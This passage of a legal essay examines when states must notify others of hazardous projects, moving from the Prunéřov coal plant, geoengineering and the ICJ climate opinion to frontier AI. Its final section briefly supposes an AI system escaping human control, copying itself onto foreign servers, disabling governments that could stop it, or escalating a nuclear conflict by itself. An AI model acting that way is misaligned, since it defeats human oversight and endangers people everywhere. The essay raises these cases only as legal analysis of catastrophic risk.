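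The delay came from a political crisis over the plant's efficiency. In January the environment minister, Jan Dusík, announced an independent international review. The consultancy DNV (2010), in *Third Party Assessment of the Comprehensive Refurbishment of the Prunéřov II*, found that the proposed efficiency of 40 per cent fell short of the 42 per cent minimum in the European reference documents, and that the company's technical reasons did not justify the gap. It calculated that the gap would add 205,082 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Lopes records that Dusík resigned in March after the prime minister pressed him to approve the project. His successor, Rut Bízková, approved it in April. Greenpeace (2010), which was not a neutral observer, called the approval a manipulated political decision and noted that Bízková had once worked for ČEZ.

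As a condition of approval, Ministerstvo životního prostředí (2010), in *Posouzení dopadů na životní prostředí záměru komplexní obnovy elektrárny Prunéřov II*, required ČEZ to save the same 205,082 tonnes a year elsewhere for as long as the plant operated. The ministry also listed Micronesia among the objectors and met a climatologist who was preparing an opinion on the plant's possible effects there, but it did not accept Micronesia as an affected state. The field for an affected state is blank in the official project register, CENIA's *Komplexní obnova elektrárny Prunéřov II 3 x 250MWe* (2010). The Climate Litigation Database's *Micronesia Transboundary EIA Request* lists the request as "granted", but the Czech documents contradict this.

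The reasons for the refusal appear in a case brought by the Czech legal group, now called Frank Bold, that had advised Micronesia. According to Krajský soud v Ústí nad Labem, the ministry had ruled out serious effects abroad because the rebuilt plant would emit less than the old one. In July 2011 it also explained at length why Micronesia's request did not meet the statutory conditions. Frank Bold argued that cross-border effects would be zero only if the plant closed and a source with no emissions replaced it. The ministry was comparing the project with the old plant running as before, while Frank Bold was comparing it with closure, in which case the project adds decades of emissions. Closure was at least as realistic a baseline, since the old units were nearing the end of their life, but the court did not choose between the two. It dismissed the action, holding that an association could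 complain only about violations of its own procedural rights, not the substance of the ministry's findings.

Frank Bold's *Climate EIA Precedent* acknowledges that the final decision officially rejected Micronesia's concerns, but cites as achievements the assessment of climate impacts and the required savings of more than five million tonnes over 25 years. The savings were real, but it is hard to credit them to Micronesia's status as a threatened state. They compensated for a shortfall in efficiency that Czech campaigners had been complaining about since before Micronesia wrote its first letter, and any Czech objector could have made the same argument. Micronesia was not admitted to the procedure on the argument about the rising sea, which only a country in its position could make about its own territory.

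### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would change the climate on purpose, by reflecting some sunlight back into space, whereas Prunéřov affected it as a by-product of making electricity. In the most discussed version, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. One state could do this alone, and it would affect every country.

*Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) lists changes in regional rainfall, disruption of the monsoon and damage to the ozone layer among the possible side effects of the spraying, and says some regions could suffer much more than others. A state that benefits from a warmer climate might even claim that the cooling itself harms it. If the spraying stopped suddenly, temperatures would rise very quickly, so a list of the states affected by normal operation could leave out some that a sudden stop would affect.

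Climate models could in principle help a government draw up such a list by showing where rainfall would drop enough to damage crops. But the dispute over baselines would arise again, and it would be worse. Suppose a country would get less rain with geoengineering than it gets today, but more than it would get if warming continued unchecked. The state of origin would consider that country a beneficiary, but the country might well consider itself a victim. The definition of an affected state in the ILC Articles does not specify which comparison to use. Sulyok also warns that states could come into conflict over bad weather merely because they believed another country's project had caused it. A government would do little to prevent this by notifying only the countries its own model identified.

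Legal writers disagree about whether a state may spray particles into the stratosphere at all, which is a more basic question than whom it must notify. Sulyok argues that the duty of prevention already limits geoengineering, contrary to policy discussions that proceed as if no universal rule applied. She cites scholars who think the harm from a sudden stop is foreseeable enough to prohibit spraying altogether. Hundreds of academics have signed an open letter calling for a global agreement not to use the technology. If the scholars Sulyok cites are right, there is no lawful deployment to notify states about. If prevention only requires a state to act with care, deployment may be lawful and whom to notify becomes a pressing question. The International Law Commission has not resolved this. Its special rapporteur on the atmosphere noted the risks of stratospheric spraying without taking a position,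 and under its 2021 draft guidelines geoengineering is subject to any applicable rules of international law.

It is also unsettled whether research requires as much care as deployment. A small outdoor experiment would probably do no significant harm abroad, so under the usual threshold states would not have to give notice of it, even if the research made later deployment more likely. Governments have had a say without waiting for a legal right to one. When Switzerland proposed further work on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, African countries objected, without having to prove that they were affected states, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

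### Why some claims did better than others

States got furthest when they could show a physical route from the source to their own territory, and distance was never the decisive problem. Austria had an accident analysis, and Australia had measurable fallout. Micronesia had a sound general theory of how emissions raise the sea, but could not link one power station's emissions to a particular loss of land.

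The size of a project's contribution to the harm also matters. Prunéřov was almost certain to cause a minute part of a very large harm. Hinkley was very unlikely to cause an accident, but if one happened, the reactor would be responsible for all of it. An official in the state of origin might see both risks as small, but the rules on prevention deal much more readily with Hinkley's, because the ILC Articles expressly cover a low probability of disaster and have no comparable provision for a tiny share of one. Losing control of a single frontier AI system would be a risk like Hinkley's, so ČEZ's argument about marginal contributions would be of little use to the system's developer. The Austrian agency had an established method for estimating how much radioactive material an accident would release and where it would go, but AI assessors currently have no equivalent.

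The severity of the possible harm persuaded the two treaty committees, but not the parties at Minsk, who would have had to endorse a recommendation against a major government with a reactor under construction. Czech ministers faced similar pressure over a plant that supplied electricity and heated nearby towns. States of origin found it easier to offer something else than to recognise distant states as affected. Britain sent information, the Czech ministry required ČEZ to make savings, and France made a public promise. Sizewell C comes closest to an exception because Austria took part in the procedure itself, after Britain had been through years of argument over Hinkley.

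Micronesia's reasoning would have entitled every country with a low-lying coast to the same notice. Micronesia asked only on its own behalf, so the Czech ministry did not have to say how it would respond if all those countries asked.

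## What have courts and jurists said about notice when harm is global?

On 23 July 2025, fifteen years after the Czech government approved the Prunéřov plant, the ICJ issued an advisory opinion on the kind of harm that Micronesia had complained about. The UN General Assembly had asked the Court in March 2023 what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and what follows if they fail to do it. An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it carries great weight as a statement of the law, and the judges were unanimous on every conclusion in this one. Of the 457 paragraphs in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), only paragraph 299 deals mainly with notification and consultation.

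### From neighbouring states to the whole world

The Stockholm and Rio declarations extended the duty of prevention beyond neighbours' territory to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ accepted this wider duty as part of international law. But the Toronto law professor Brunnée points out in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that all the Court's judgments applying the duty arose from disputes about damage across a border. Some participants in the climate proceedings relied on that history to argue that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, and that climate change is a different kind of process because it is cumulative and global.

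The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 134. It quoted its own 1996 statement that states must respect the environment "of other States or of areas beyond national control", and concluded that the duty also applies to "global environmental concerns". The 1996 statement clearly covers more than neighbouring states, but it refers to places, and the Court's reasoning, only a few lines long, does not explain why the duty extends to global concerns. Even so, a government would now struggle to defend the narrow view, at least for environmental harm.

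In paragraph 277 the Court also accepted that the risk from climate change comes from the sum of all emitting activities over time, not from any specific one. ČEZ had made much the same observation to dismiss its plant's contribution as marginal. The Court concluded instead that states must avert the risk through a "co-ordinated and co-operative response", and that one state's conduct can engage the duty even if its emissions would be insignificant on their own. In paragraph 279 the Court confirmed that diffuse causes do not exclude the duty of prevention. Brunnée remarks that states seem no longer able to rely on the "drop in the ocean" argument that their own contributions are too small to matter.

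The Court called climate change a "quintessentially universal risk to all States", but it was more cautious about harm to individual states. Under paragraph 278, whether a specific harm or risk to a particular state counts as an adverse effect of climate change depends on the facts of each case. A general risk is therefore enough to oblige a state to take precautions, but not to prove that a given project endangers a given country.

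### The wording of paragraph 299

According to the United Nations text, the Court said in paragraph 299 that due diligence "sometimes also implies" an obligation to notify and consult other states in good faith. It repeated the two conditions from its 2015 judgment, that there is a risk of significant harm and that notice and consultation are needed to determine the right preventive measures. The Court added that, because of how climate change comes about, notice and consultation are "particularly warranted" when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate, or when states need information to co-operate meaningfully.

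The word "sometimes" means that a state can owe a duty of prevention without owing anyone notice. For example, every state has to regulate traffic emissions, but nobody expects it to notify every other state of a new bus route.

Under the necessity condition, notice is a means of choosing precautions. A state of origin that believes it already knows which precautions to take could therefore argue that it need not notify anyone. Other governments would struggle to rebut this, because they cannot easily show what they would have contributed to an assessment they have never seen. However, the Court added in paragraph 300 that the elements of due diligence call for an objective determination. The state's own opinion is therefore not final, but the Court did not explain how to test it.

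The recipients of notice are "other States", whereas in 2015 the ICJ had named the "potentially affected State", in the singular. The Court did not comment on the change or announce a new rule. Shorthand is the safer explanation, because the Court cited the 2015 judgment as authority for the two conditions, and a court that meant to replace an established formula would normally say so. Even Brunnée, who reads the opinion broadly, describes the duty as one to notify and consult "potentially affected States". Alternatively, the Court may have left out "affected" on purpose, because climate change affects every state and there is no list to draw up. Under either explanation, "other States" does not mean "all other States".

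The passage about collective efforts is the main novelty. In the river cases, the Court asked whether an activity would harm another state. Here it also asked whether an activity would disrupt states' joint efforts, and gave the example of a change in policy on exploiting resources linked to emissions. Suppose a major oil producer decides to open large new fields. No country could trace a flood on its coast to that decision, but governments planning to cut emissions would all want to know about it, because they might then have to cut more. They need the information as partners in a joint effort, whether or not they are in particular danger.

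This reasoning has limits. "Warranted" is weaker than "required", and the Court's formal conclusions on customary law list duties to prevent significant harm and to co-operate but do not mention notification. The Court also left states some discretion over how they co-operate. They need not conclude treaties, for instance, but they must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action.

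Micronesia would probably still have struggled to obtain notice of the Prunéřov project, because it is hard to argue that one plant with so small a share of world emissions significantly affects collective efforts. The opinion would have helped Micronesia more with its demand for an assessment. The Court considered it important that states assess the climate effects of "particularly significant" individual projects, but allowed them to cover other emitting activities through general procedures. Micronesia could have argued that a large coal plant with decades of operation ahead was significant enough. The Czech authorities could also no longer have cited the plant's small share of emissions to deny that the duty of prevention applied at all.

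### Is the opinion too general to apply?

Paragraph 299 leaves out most of what an official would need to know, including how early notice must come, what it must contain, whether the state of origin must wait for a reply, and whether notice may go through an international organisation. The Court devoted four paragraphs to impact assessment and one to notification and consultation together.

Critics have made a similar complaint about the opinion as a whole, accusing the Court of "extreme formalism" and of producing a "scholarly dissertation", according to *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026). Judge Yusuf argued in a separate opinion that the Court had in effect rewritten the General Assembly's question. In his view, the Assembly wanted to know what happens when certain states breach their obligations and harm more vulnerable ones, but the Court answered for states in general.

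Two other judges compared the opinion to the Delphic oracle. Judge Tomka was complaining about a passage on whether a state survives when the sea covers its territory, which has little to do with notice. Judge Nolte, whose concern was broader, thought it remained to be seen whether people would wrongly treat the opinion as encouragement to litigate where political will was lacking.

Papadaki partly defends the Court. She argues that general statements can support later development of the law, and shows that the International Law Commission already relies on the opinion in several projects. In her first report on due diligence, for example, Penelope Ridings credits the recent advisory opinions with clarifying the factors that determine whether a state has been diligent. But Papadaki doubts that Ridings's report identifies those factors clearly. The Court could also reply that it was asked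 a general question and was not judging any particular state.

The criticism is nonetheless fair when it comes to notice. A government that wanted to comply with paragraph 299 would learn that it might have to notify other states, but not what to tell them or when. For that, it would have to go back to the 2015 judgment and the ILC Articles, which suit a small number of affected states. The vagueness also helps both sides in a dispute, because a state of origin can quote "sometimes" and a state that wants information can quote "particularly warranted".

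### Reporting under the law of the sea

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had given its own climate opinion on 21 May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. ITLOS (2024) could be more definite about reporting because it was interpreting the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty with express rules on the subject.

Article 204 of the Convention requires states to try to monitor the risks and effects of marine pollution. Article 205 requires them to publish the results or give them to competent international organisations, which should make them available to all states. Article 206 covers planned activities. If a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the sea, it must assess the effects as far as practicable and report the results in the same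 way. The tribunal held that these articles cover greenhouse gas emissions, including their cumulative effects.

A state can comply with these articles without deciding which countries are affected, because the reports are for everyone. ITLOS explained that the reporting rule is based on the assumption that sharing information about risks is among the most effective ways to protect the sea.

But a published report gives other states much less than notification and consultation would. Articles 205 and 206 do not give a government that reads the report a right to request talks or propose changes. The timing is also uncertain, because ITLOS stated that a state must assess a planned activity before carrying it out and disseminate the results "thereafter", which does not clearly mean before work begins. If reports arrive after the decision, other states would be in the same position as Argentina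 in *Pulp Mills*. The tribunal also left the content and procedure of the assessment largely to each state's own legislation.

Article 198 of the Convention sets a separate notification rule for emergencies. A state that learns of actual or imminent pollution damage to the sea must immediately warn the states it considers likely to be affected and the competent international organisations. The Convention therefore combines urgent warnings to affected states with routine reports to everyone, but neither amounts to consulting every state early. The tribunal based its conclusions about co-operation on articles other than 198.

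### Obligations owed to every state

In *Nuclear Tests*, Australia claimed a right shared by every state. Today that claim would depend on obligations *erga omnes* ("towards all"). A state owes such an obligation to the international community as a whole, and every state has a legal interest in its performance. The ban on genocide is the standard example. Treaties can create similar obligations among their parties, called obligations *erga omnes partes*.

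For a long time the idea had little practical effect. Papadaki recalls that in 1990 the legal scholar Hugh Thirlway thought it might be an "empty gesture" except for genocide. States now regularly bring cases on this basis. For example, Canada and the Netherlands sued Syria in 2023 under the Convention against Torture.

In paragraph 440 of the climate opinion, the Court held that states' obligations to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, in particular the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are obligations *erga omnes*. According to Brunnée, this was the first time the Court had said so about preventing harm to the environment beyond national jurisdiction. The Court reasoned that all states have a common interest in protecting global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. This reasoning does not easily extend to hazardous activities that don't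 threaten a global commons. For example, the opinion does not show that a state owes the whole world a duty to prevent harm from a paper mill that endangers only the next country downstream.

*Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001 as a separate text from the ILC Articles on prevention, sets out who may complain of a breach. The United Nations General Assembly welcomed the Commission's adoption of it, and the ICJ relied on it in the climate opinion.

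Under Article 42, a state is injured if another state breaches an obligation owed to it individually. It can also be injured by the breach of an obligation owed to a group of states or to the international community, but only if the breach specially affects that state or radically changes the position of all the states to which the obligation is owed, as regards their own further performance. An oil spill on the high seas might specially affect the country whose beaches it fouls. A secret weapons programme in breach of a disarmament treaty might change the position of every party, since each had agreed to disarm only because the others would.

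Article 48 gives a more limited right to states that are not injured. Any of them may invoke another state's responsibility for breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, or one that protects the collective interest of a group that includes the complaining state.

What a state can claim depends on which article applies. An injured state can seek reparation for itself. The Court explained in paragraph 443 that a state that isn't injured cannot, but it can demand that the offending state end the breach, give assurances against repetition, and make reparation to the injured state or other beneficiaries. An obligation *erga omnes* gives every state a legal interest, but a court still needs both states' consent to its jurisdiction, as Papadaki notes.

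### Does a right to complain include a right to notice?

If states have a duty to every other state to prevent harm, and notification is part of that duty, one could argue that they must notify every state.

Brunnée supports much of this argument. She thinks it "stands to reason" that all obligations to prevent harm to the climate system, including the procedural ones, are owed *erga omnes*. The Court described notification and consultation as elements of the duty of prevention, and it used the plural "obligations" when it discussed their *erga omnes* character. It did not say specifically that notification is owed to all, but her interpretation is natural.

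Even if she is right, it does not follow that every state is entitled to notice. Suppose state A plans to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. Its assessment shows a serious risk to rainfall in state B but none to state C, and A notifies nobody. If notification is an obligation *erga omnes*, C may complain that A failed to notify B, and may ask a court to order A to do so. But C can complain that it was not notified itself only if the notification rule required A to notify C. Similarly, The Gambia could sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention, but this did not give it a right to be consulted in advance about Myanmar's policies.

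Lawyers distinguish between primary rules, which set out how states must behave, and secondary rules, which determine the consequences of a breach. Paragraph 299 concerns a primary rule, while Articles 42 and 48 contain secondary ones. Calling an obligation *erga omnes* lets more states act on a breach but does not change what the obligation requires. If it did, the Court would have contradicted itself by holding both that notice is due only "sometimes" and that every state is always entitled to it.

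The right to complain can still be useful before any harm occurs. The Court held that a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not it causes damage, and Brunnée treats this as one of the opinion's main clarifications. She argues that a state's failure to assess a climate risk could itself violate the duty of prevention. Another state could therefore object as soon as the state of origin skipped the assessment, but only if the objecting state knew about the project.

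This does provide a good argument for changing the primary rule. If every state has a legal interest in prevention, every state has reason to want the information it needs to check whether others are complying. The Institut de Droit International (Institute of International Law) proposed such a rule a few weeks after the climate opinion.

### The Institute's rule for areas outside any state

The ILC Articles leave a gap because a project that threatens only the open ocean may have no affected state to notify. The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. The Institute adopted this resolution at a session in Rabat, and the final text is dated 27 August 2025. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers,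 so its resolutions do not bind states, though they can influence how courts and governments understand the law.

Article 5 of the resolution requires a risk assessment before a state undertakes or permits an activity, if there are "plausible indications" that the activity may harm these areas. Under Article 6(1), a state whose assessment indicates a risk must take "appropriate and timely measures to notify all other States" and provide relevant information. The same applies if the state learns of the risk in another way, or if the activity is already under way. The state may act under existing international agreements and through competent international organisations, among other means.

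The second paragraph of Article 6 requires timely, good-faith consultations aimed at adopting preventive measures, but does not specify with whom. This is probably sensible, since consulting every government in the world would be hard, but it leaves open whether a state that asks to be consulted can insist on it. The third paragraph requires states to share information and consult about precautions where an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm. The fourth requires them to make the information public as far as possible.

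The Institute of International Law went further than the ICJ. Its rule names all other states as recipients and applies even when notice is not necessary to determine preventive measures. Article 7 declares the obligations in the resolution *erga omnes*, so any state could complain if another failed to give notice. Article 7 alone would not let a state left uninformed complain about its own exclusion, but Article 6 does, because it makes every state a recipient. The ICJ's paragraph 299 does not clearly allow such a complaint.

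The rule is less demanding in other respects. A state must take appropriate measures to notify, but it does not have to prove that every foreign ministry received the notice. Notice must be "timely" but need not come before authorisation, and there is no waiting period. A state of origin could probably comply by circulating its assessment through a suitable organisation, if one existed.

The resolution should be treated with some caution as evidence of existing law. Its preamble refers to both "clarification and progressive development", and the text does not identify which articles restate current rules and which propose new ones. Brunnée was one of its two rapporteurs, with Nico Schrijver, so the resolution and her commentary on the ICJ opinion are not independent support for the same view. The Court's opinion five weeks earlier did not require states to notify "all other States", although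 the Court had the opportunity to do so.

The resolution also covers only the environment of the areas it lists. An engineered pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack would cause damage mainly inside states, so the Institute's rule would not apply. A state would have to try to notify every government of a serious threat to the open ocean, but if its project threatened the population of every country, it would have to work out which countries were affected states.

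## Does a global catastrophic risk from AI make every state an affected state?

The argument that every state is an affected state needs only the definitions in the ILC Articles and two claims about frontier AI:

1. Under Article 2(a), a risk of significant transboundary harm includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".
2. Developing some frontier AI systems carries a low probability of disaster.
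3. The disaster would reach the territory of every state.
4. Every state is therefore a "State likely to be affected", and the state of origin owes each of them notice.

The conclusion that every state is affected follows from the premises because Article 2(e) treats a state as affected whenever its territory faces a risk of significant harm from the activity. A government that does not want to notify every other state must reject one of the claims about AI, show that the Articles do not cover this kind of harm, or deny that they reflect binding law on this point.

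### How probability and magnitude combine

According to the International Law Commission, the threshold depends on the "combined effect" of how likely an accident is and how much injury it would cause. The Commission took the idea from a 1990 UNECE code of conduct on accidental water pollution.

Suppose a government is considering two factories near its border. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 100,000 people in the next country. The second has a 1 in 2 chance of a leak that would kill 200. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected value, which is the average result if the same gamble were repeated many times:

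- First factory: 1/1,000 × 100,000 = 100 expected deaths
- Second factory: 1/2 × 200 = 100 expected deaths

Both factories fall under Article 2(a), the first because it has a small chance of causing disaster and the second because it has a high chance of causing significant harm. The Commission describes these kinds of risk as the poles of a spectrum.

The two risks differ even though their expected death tolls are equal. The first factory will most probably kill nobody, but if it explodes, it may destroy a city along with the hospitals and officials that would have organised the rescue. The neighbouring country would recover from the leak, whereas nobody would be left to recover from human extinction. The estimates may also differ in reliability, since engineers might know the leak rate from decades of records, while the 1 in 1,000 could be little more than a guess. If the true chance of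 an explosion is 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is 1,000.

Multiplying probability by harm gives strange results when the possible harm is extinction. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 80 million chance of killing everyone comes to 100 expected deaths. If that were enough to require notification, states would have to notify the world of projects that hardly anyone considers dangerous. The International Law Commission chose its combined test of probability and harm partly so that the duties would not apply to "virtually any activity", and it did not ask anyone to multiply the two. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that the combined level of risk and harm is one consideration "among other factors". Article 2(a) sets no minimum probability for disastrous harm, so someone has to judge when a chance is too small to count.

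### Does frontier AI carry a risk of disaster?

That judgement is especially hard for AI. Tran notes that experts dispute how likely catastrophic AI harm is, how it would come about and how quickly. Tran calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes. Without them, an official cannot easily say whether the chance of disaster is low, which would require notice, or negligible, which would not.

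A state of origin might add that nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, acknowledges that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm and that AI agents may act unpredictably. The International Law Commission also accepts that a state of origin does not bear the risk of "unforeseeable consequences". But it requires the state to keep looking for activities that carry a risk, so a government cannot plead ignorance of risks it could have discovered. A properly informed observer needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. For example, a leak at a chemical plant is foreseeable even if nobody can predict which valve will fail.

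Druzin and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to this uncertainty. They claim that experts generally agree the probability of extinction from AI is above zero. Since extinction is irreversible, a state that waits for proof may get it too late. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, which would apply without any treaty on AI, and that the principle began in environmental law but now covers every existential risk.

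The argument's weak point is its "above zero" threshold, which almost anything would meet. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, studies the dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics claimed it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and some asked courts in several countries to stop it. Virtually all its supporters said it was safe. If any probability above zero were enough, the collider's host states would have owed notice to every government on Earth.

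The International Court of Justice's climate opinion offers a better test. The court agreed with an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". AI meets this test more easily than the collider did, because many of the warnings come from people who build the technology. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, observes that the loudest calls for international regulation have come from scientists deeply involved in AI research. Druzin and colleagues list Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among those who have expressed concern about existential risk. They may be wrong, or may have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, but a government would struggle to claim that no informed observer had seen the danger.

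Precaution supports a duty to assess the danger more firmly than a duty to notify others of it. The International Court of Justice treats precaution as a guide to how carefully a state must act. A state with plausible indications of danger must investigate, but it need not notify others if a competent investigation finds the danger negligible. If the investigation is inconclusive, precaution is still a reason to notify. It is a stronger reason for notifying than for banning the project, because Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures" and sending an assessment costs far less than abandoning a product.

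Someone still has to decide whether the investigation was competent. Arvidsson describes how difficult this is for an outsider, who may have to rely on the people under review because few others understand the science. If nobody can quantify the risk, the outsider may dismiss it as too speculative. Arvidsson therefore proposes examining the reliability of the assessment instead of the probability of the disaster. A reviewer would ask whether the underlying theory is sound, whether the work contains errors, and whether the assessors are biased or neglectful. An official could ask an AI company these questions without having an opinion on the odds of extinction. If the only people who judged a system safe were employees whose bonuses depended on its release, the official would have good reason not to rely on their finding.

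Even so, the premise holds only for some systems. The International Law Commission observes that, outside a few ultra-hazardous fields, risk depends mainly on "the particular application, the specific context and the manner of operation". A model that does nothing new and runs on an isolated computer does not pose the same risk as one that can find unknown security flaws and has internet access. ICT4Peace would limit its proposed binding rules to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. A government could use such a threshold to decide which projects need a full assessment, but it would still have to assess each of them.

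### Physical consequences and human choices

A state of origin that acknowledges the risk can still rely on the Articles' limit to "physical consequences". In its commentary, the International Law Commission requires the activity itself to have "a physical quality" and the harm to result from that quality.

Training an AI system is computation, and the danger comes from what the software can do rather than from the data centre's physical effects, such as heat. A lawyer could argue that what the software can do is not a physical quality in the Commission's sense. But software can open a dam's gates or switch off a ventilator, and the water and the lack of oxygen then act "in response to a natural law", as the commentary requires. The Commission meant to exclude economic policy, and a rise in interest rates has little in common with an AI system that wrecks a city's water supply. The objection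 therefore has some support in the wording, but almost none in the Commission's purpose where people die or equipment breaks.

Customary law does not easily solve the problem. The International Court of Justice describes notification as part of preventing significant harm to the environment, whereas the Articles also protect persons and property. Read literally, the Court's wording would not cover an engineered disease that infected only humans. A broader reading is possible, since the Court traces the duty of prevention partly to *Corfu Channel*, which concerned ships and sailors, but anyone relying on custom would have to argue for it.

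A state of origin could argue that a terrorist's use of an AI system is the kind of intervening decision that the Articles exclude. But the Commission's example of such a decision is the use of stockpiled weapons in war, which governments decide on and answer for under other rules. Guarding against criminal misuse, by contrast, is a familiar part of due diligence.

In the *Alabama* arbitration, the United States defined due diligence to include a duty to "deter designing men from committing acts of war", a definition the International Law Commission has quoted. The Partnership on AI likewise argues in Just Security that a state's duty of care towards other countries covers harm from AI agents whether they malfunction or someone misuses them, though it says only that international law "arguably" imposes this duty. Neither source discusses notifying other states before a project begins.

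Even if foreseeable misuse counts, the combined test would not require a state to notify the world about chemistry textbooks. A textbook adds almost nothing to what a would-be poisoner can already find out, so it barely changes the probability of disaster. For an AI system, assessors would have to compare what a malicious person could do with and without the system. A state of origin will want the baseline to include every dangerous tool already available elsewhere, much as the Czech environment ministry used the old Prunéřov plant as the baseline for the rebuilt one.

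### Would the harm reach every state?

Whether the harm would reach every state depends on which danger the assessors consider and how they count the harm. Suppose an AI-related disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 100,000 people, spread evenly over 190 countries. Each country then faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 526 deaths. The Commission excludes very low probabilities of harm that is merely significant, so the state of origin might tell each government that its own share is too small to require notification, even though together they face a disaster. Article 2 does not expressly rule this out. It would be better to add the shares together, since otherwise a state could escape the duty to notify because its project endangered more countries. This problem does not arise for harm on the scale of extinction, because each country's share would itself be a disaster.

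If an AI system escaped human control and set out to disable every government that could stop it, it could reach every country without any further human decision. But loss of control also includes milder events, such as a system copying itself onto servers in a dozen countries and damaging only the companies that own those servers. If assessors have good evidence that the milder event could happen but merely cannot rule out the extreme one, they have strong grounds for listing a dozen states as affected and much weaker grounds for listing all of them.

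*Engineered pathogens* are the clearest case of a risk that makes every state an affected state. *An Ounce of Prevention* (Ortiz, 2025) applies the duty of prevention to diseases that emerge from the wildlife trade and live-animal markets. An engineered disease would start differently but would spread from person to person in the same way. A state that might keep it out by closing its borders would still be an affected state, because the definition requires only a risk of harm. The difficult part is showing that the AI system makes such a disease materially more likely.

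A cyberattack on widely used software could do serious damage in many countries, but a country whose hospitals and power stations barely depend on that software might suffer only inconvenience. Most states would probably qualify as affected, though not necessarily all. The International Law Commission accepts that what counts as "significant" harm can change over time, so more states would qualify as they come to depend on computers.

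The law is also less settled for cyberattacks than for disease. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an international expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, recognises only a limited duty of due diligence, which doesn't require states to prevent or monitor harmful operations and applies only once they know of one. If this is right, a state that hosts an AI developer has no duty to act until it learns of a particular attack. The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), warns against applying the Court's stricter environmental standard to cyber operations. He thinks a duty to notify would probably rule out operations such as Stuxnet, the malware inserted into Iranian nuclear facilities. This explains well why governments would resist the duty, but it concerns covert operations against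 a chosen target, which notice would defeat. A training run has no target and can still serve its purpose if other states are warned about it.

ICT4Peace includes a nuclear danger in the same category: AI in early-warning systems could give leaders less time to decide and lead to a catastrophic miscalculation. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm, the state of origin could argue that the order was an intervening policy decision. That argument would be hard to make if the system escalated the conflict by itself, which Tran lists among the catastrophes that might happen suddenly.

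Concentration of power could leave every state worse off without making any of them an affected state. A company or government that used AI to dominate world markets and politics could deprive other countries of their independence without injuring anyone or damaging property, and so without causing harm as the Articles define it. If the dominant power used armed force, the UN Charter's rules on force would apply, but they do not give other states a right to advance notice of the AI system.

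One general-purpose system may pose all these dangers. Any one qualifying danger is enough to make a state an affected state, so a model that could help start a pandemic would require notice to every state, even if its hacking abilities threatened only some of them.

### Can a duty owed to everyone guide anyone?

A definition of "affected state" normally separates some states from others. If it includes every state, the phrase seems redundant, and one might suspect that the drafters never meant it to apply in such a case.

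The phrase still distinguishes between activities, however. Most AI projects endanger nobody abroad, and a state of origin needs to know which ones are exceptions. Once it has found such a project, it knows that it must act before authorisation and pass on the assessment. A duty to notify every state is no less clear than a duty to notify a few. The main difficulty is consultation, since a government cannot hold serious talks with 190 others about every training run. That is a reason to change how the duty operates, but little reason to doubt that it exists.

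The lack of state practice is a more serious objection. Custom depends on practice, and states have no established practice of notifying all other governments before a company trains a frontier system. There is no worldwide treaty either. In *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle*, Maroz (2026) identifies a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the only treaty devoted to AI and notes that not every interested state can join it. Maroz considers a UN treaty premature while the risks remain so uncertain and proposes non-binding principles for now.

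However, a general rule can apply to a new technology without separate state practice for it. When the ICJ extended the duty of assessment from industrial projects to proposed activities generally, it did not require a history of assessments for road building. Maroz also maintains that existing international law applies fully to every stage of an AI system's development and use. Other governments' silence is weak evidence if they did not know that a system was being trained.

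Applying an old rule to a new activity differs from changing what the rule requires. In *Silala*, the ICJ refused to treat a broader duty to share information as custom merely because it appeared in a treaty on rivers. Requiring individual notice to 190 governments would similarly enlarge the rule, since no court has ordered anything like it. Chesterman takes a much narrower view of existing law. He writes that, without a treaty, a state whose AI systems pose a cross-border threat must use due diligence to prevent the harm and notify potentially affected states if it materialises. He concedes that for catastrophic risks such notice may not be enough to avert the threat. His account understates the general rule, because the ICJ had already held in 2015 that notice may be due while an activity is still being planned. Still, it suggests how little a specialist thought he could take for granted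 about AI.

### How AI differs from climate change

Climate change is the obvious precedent for a danger to everyone. Sayapin (2026) writes in *International Law for a Fragile World* that technological risk, like ecological risk, crosses borders, accumulates and may be irreversible, but that technological risk also involves autonomy. The differences that matter more for notification are where the danger comes from and how well scientists understand it.

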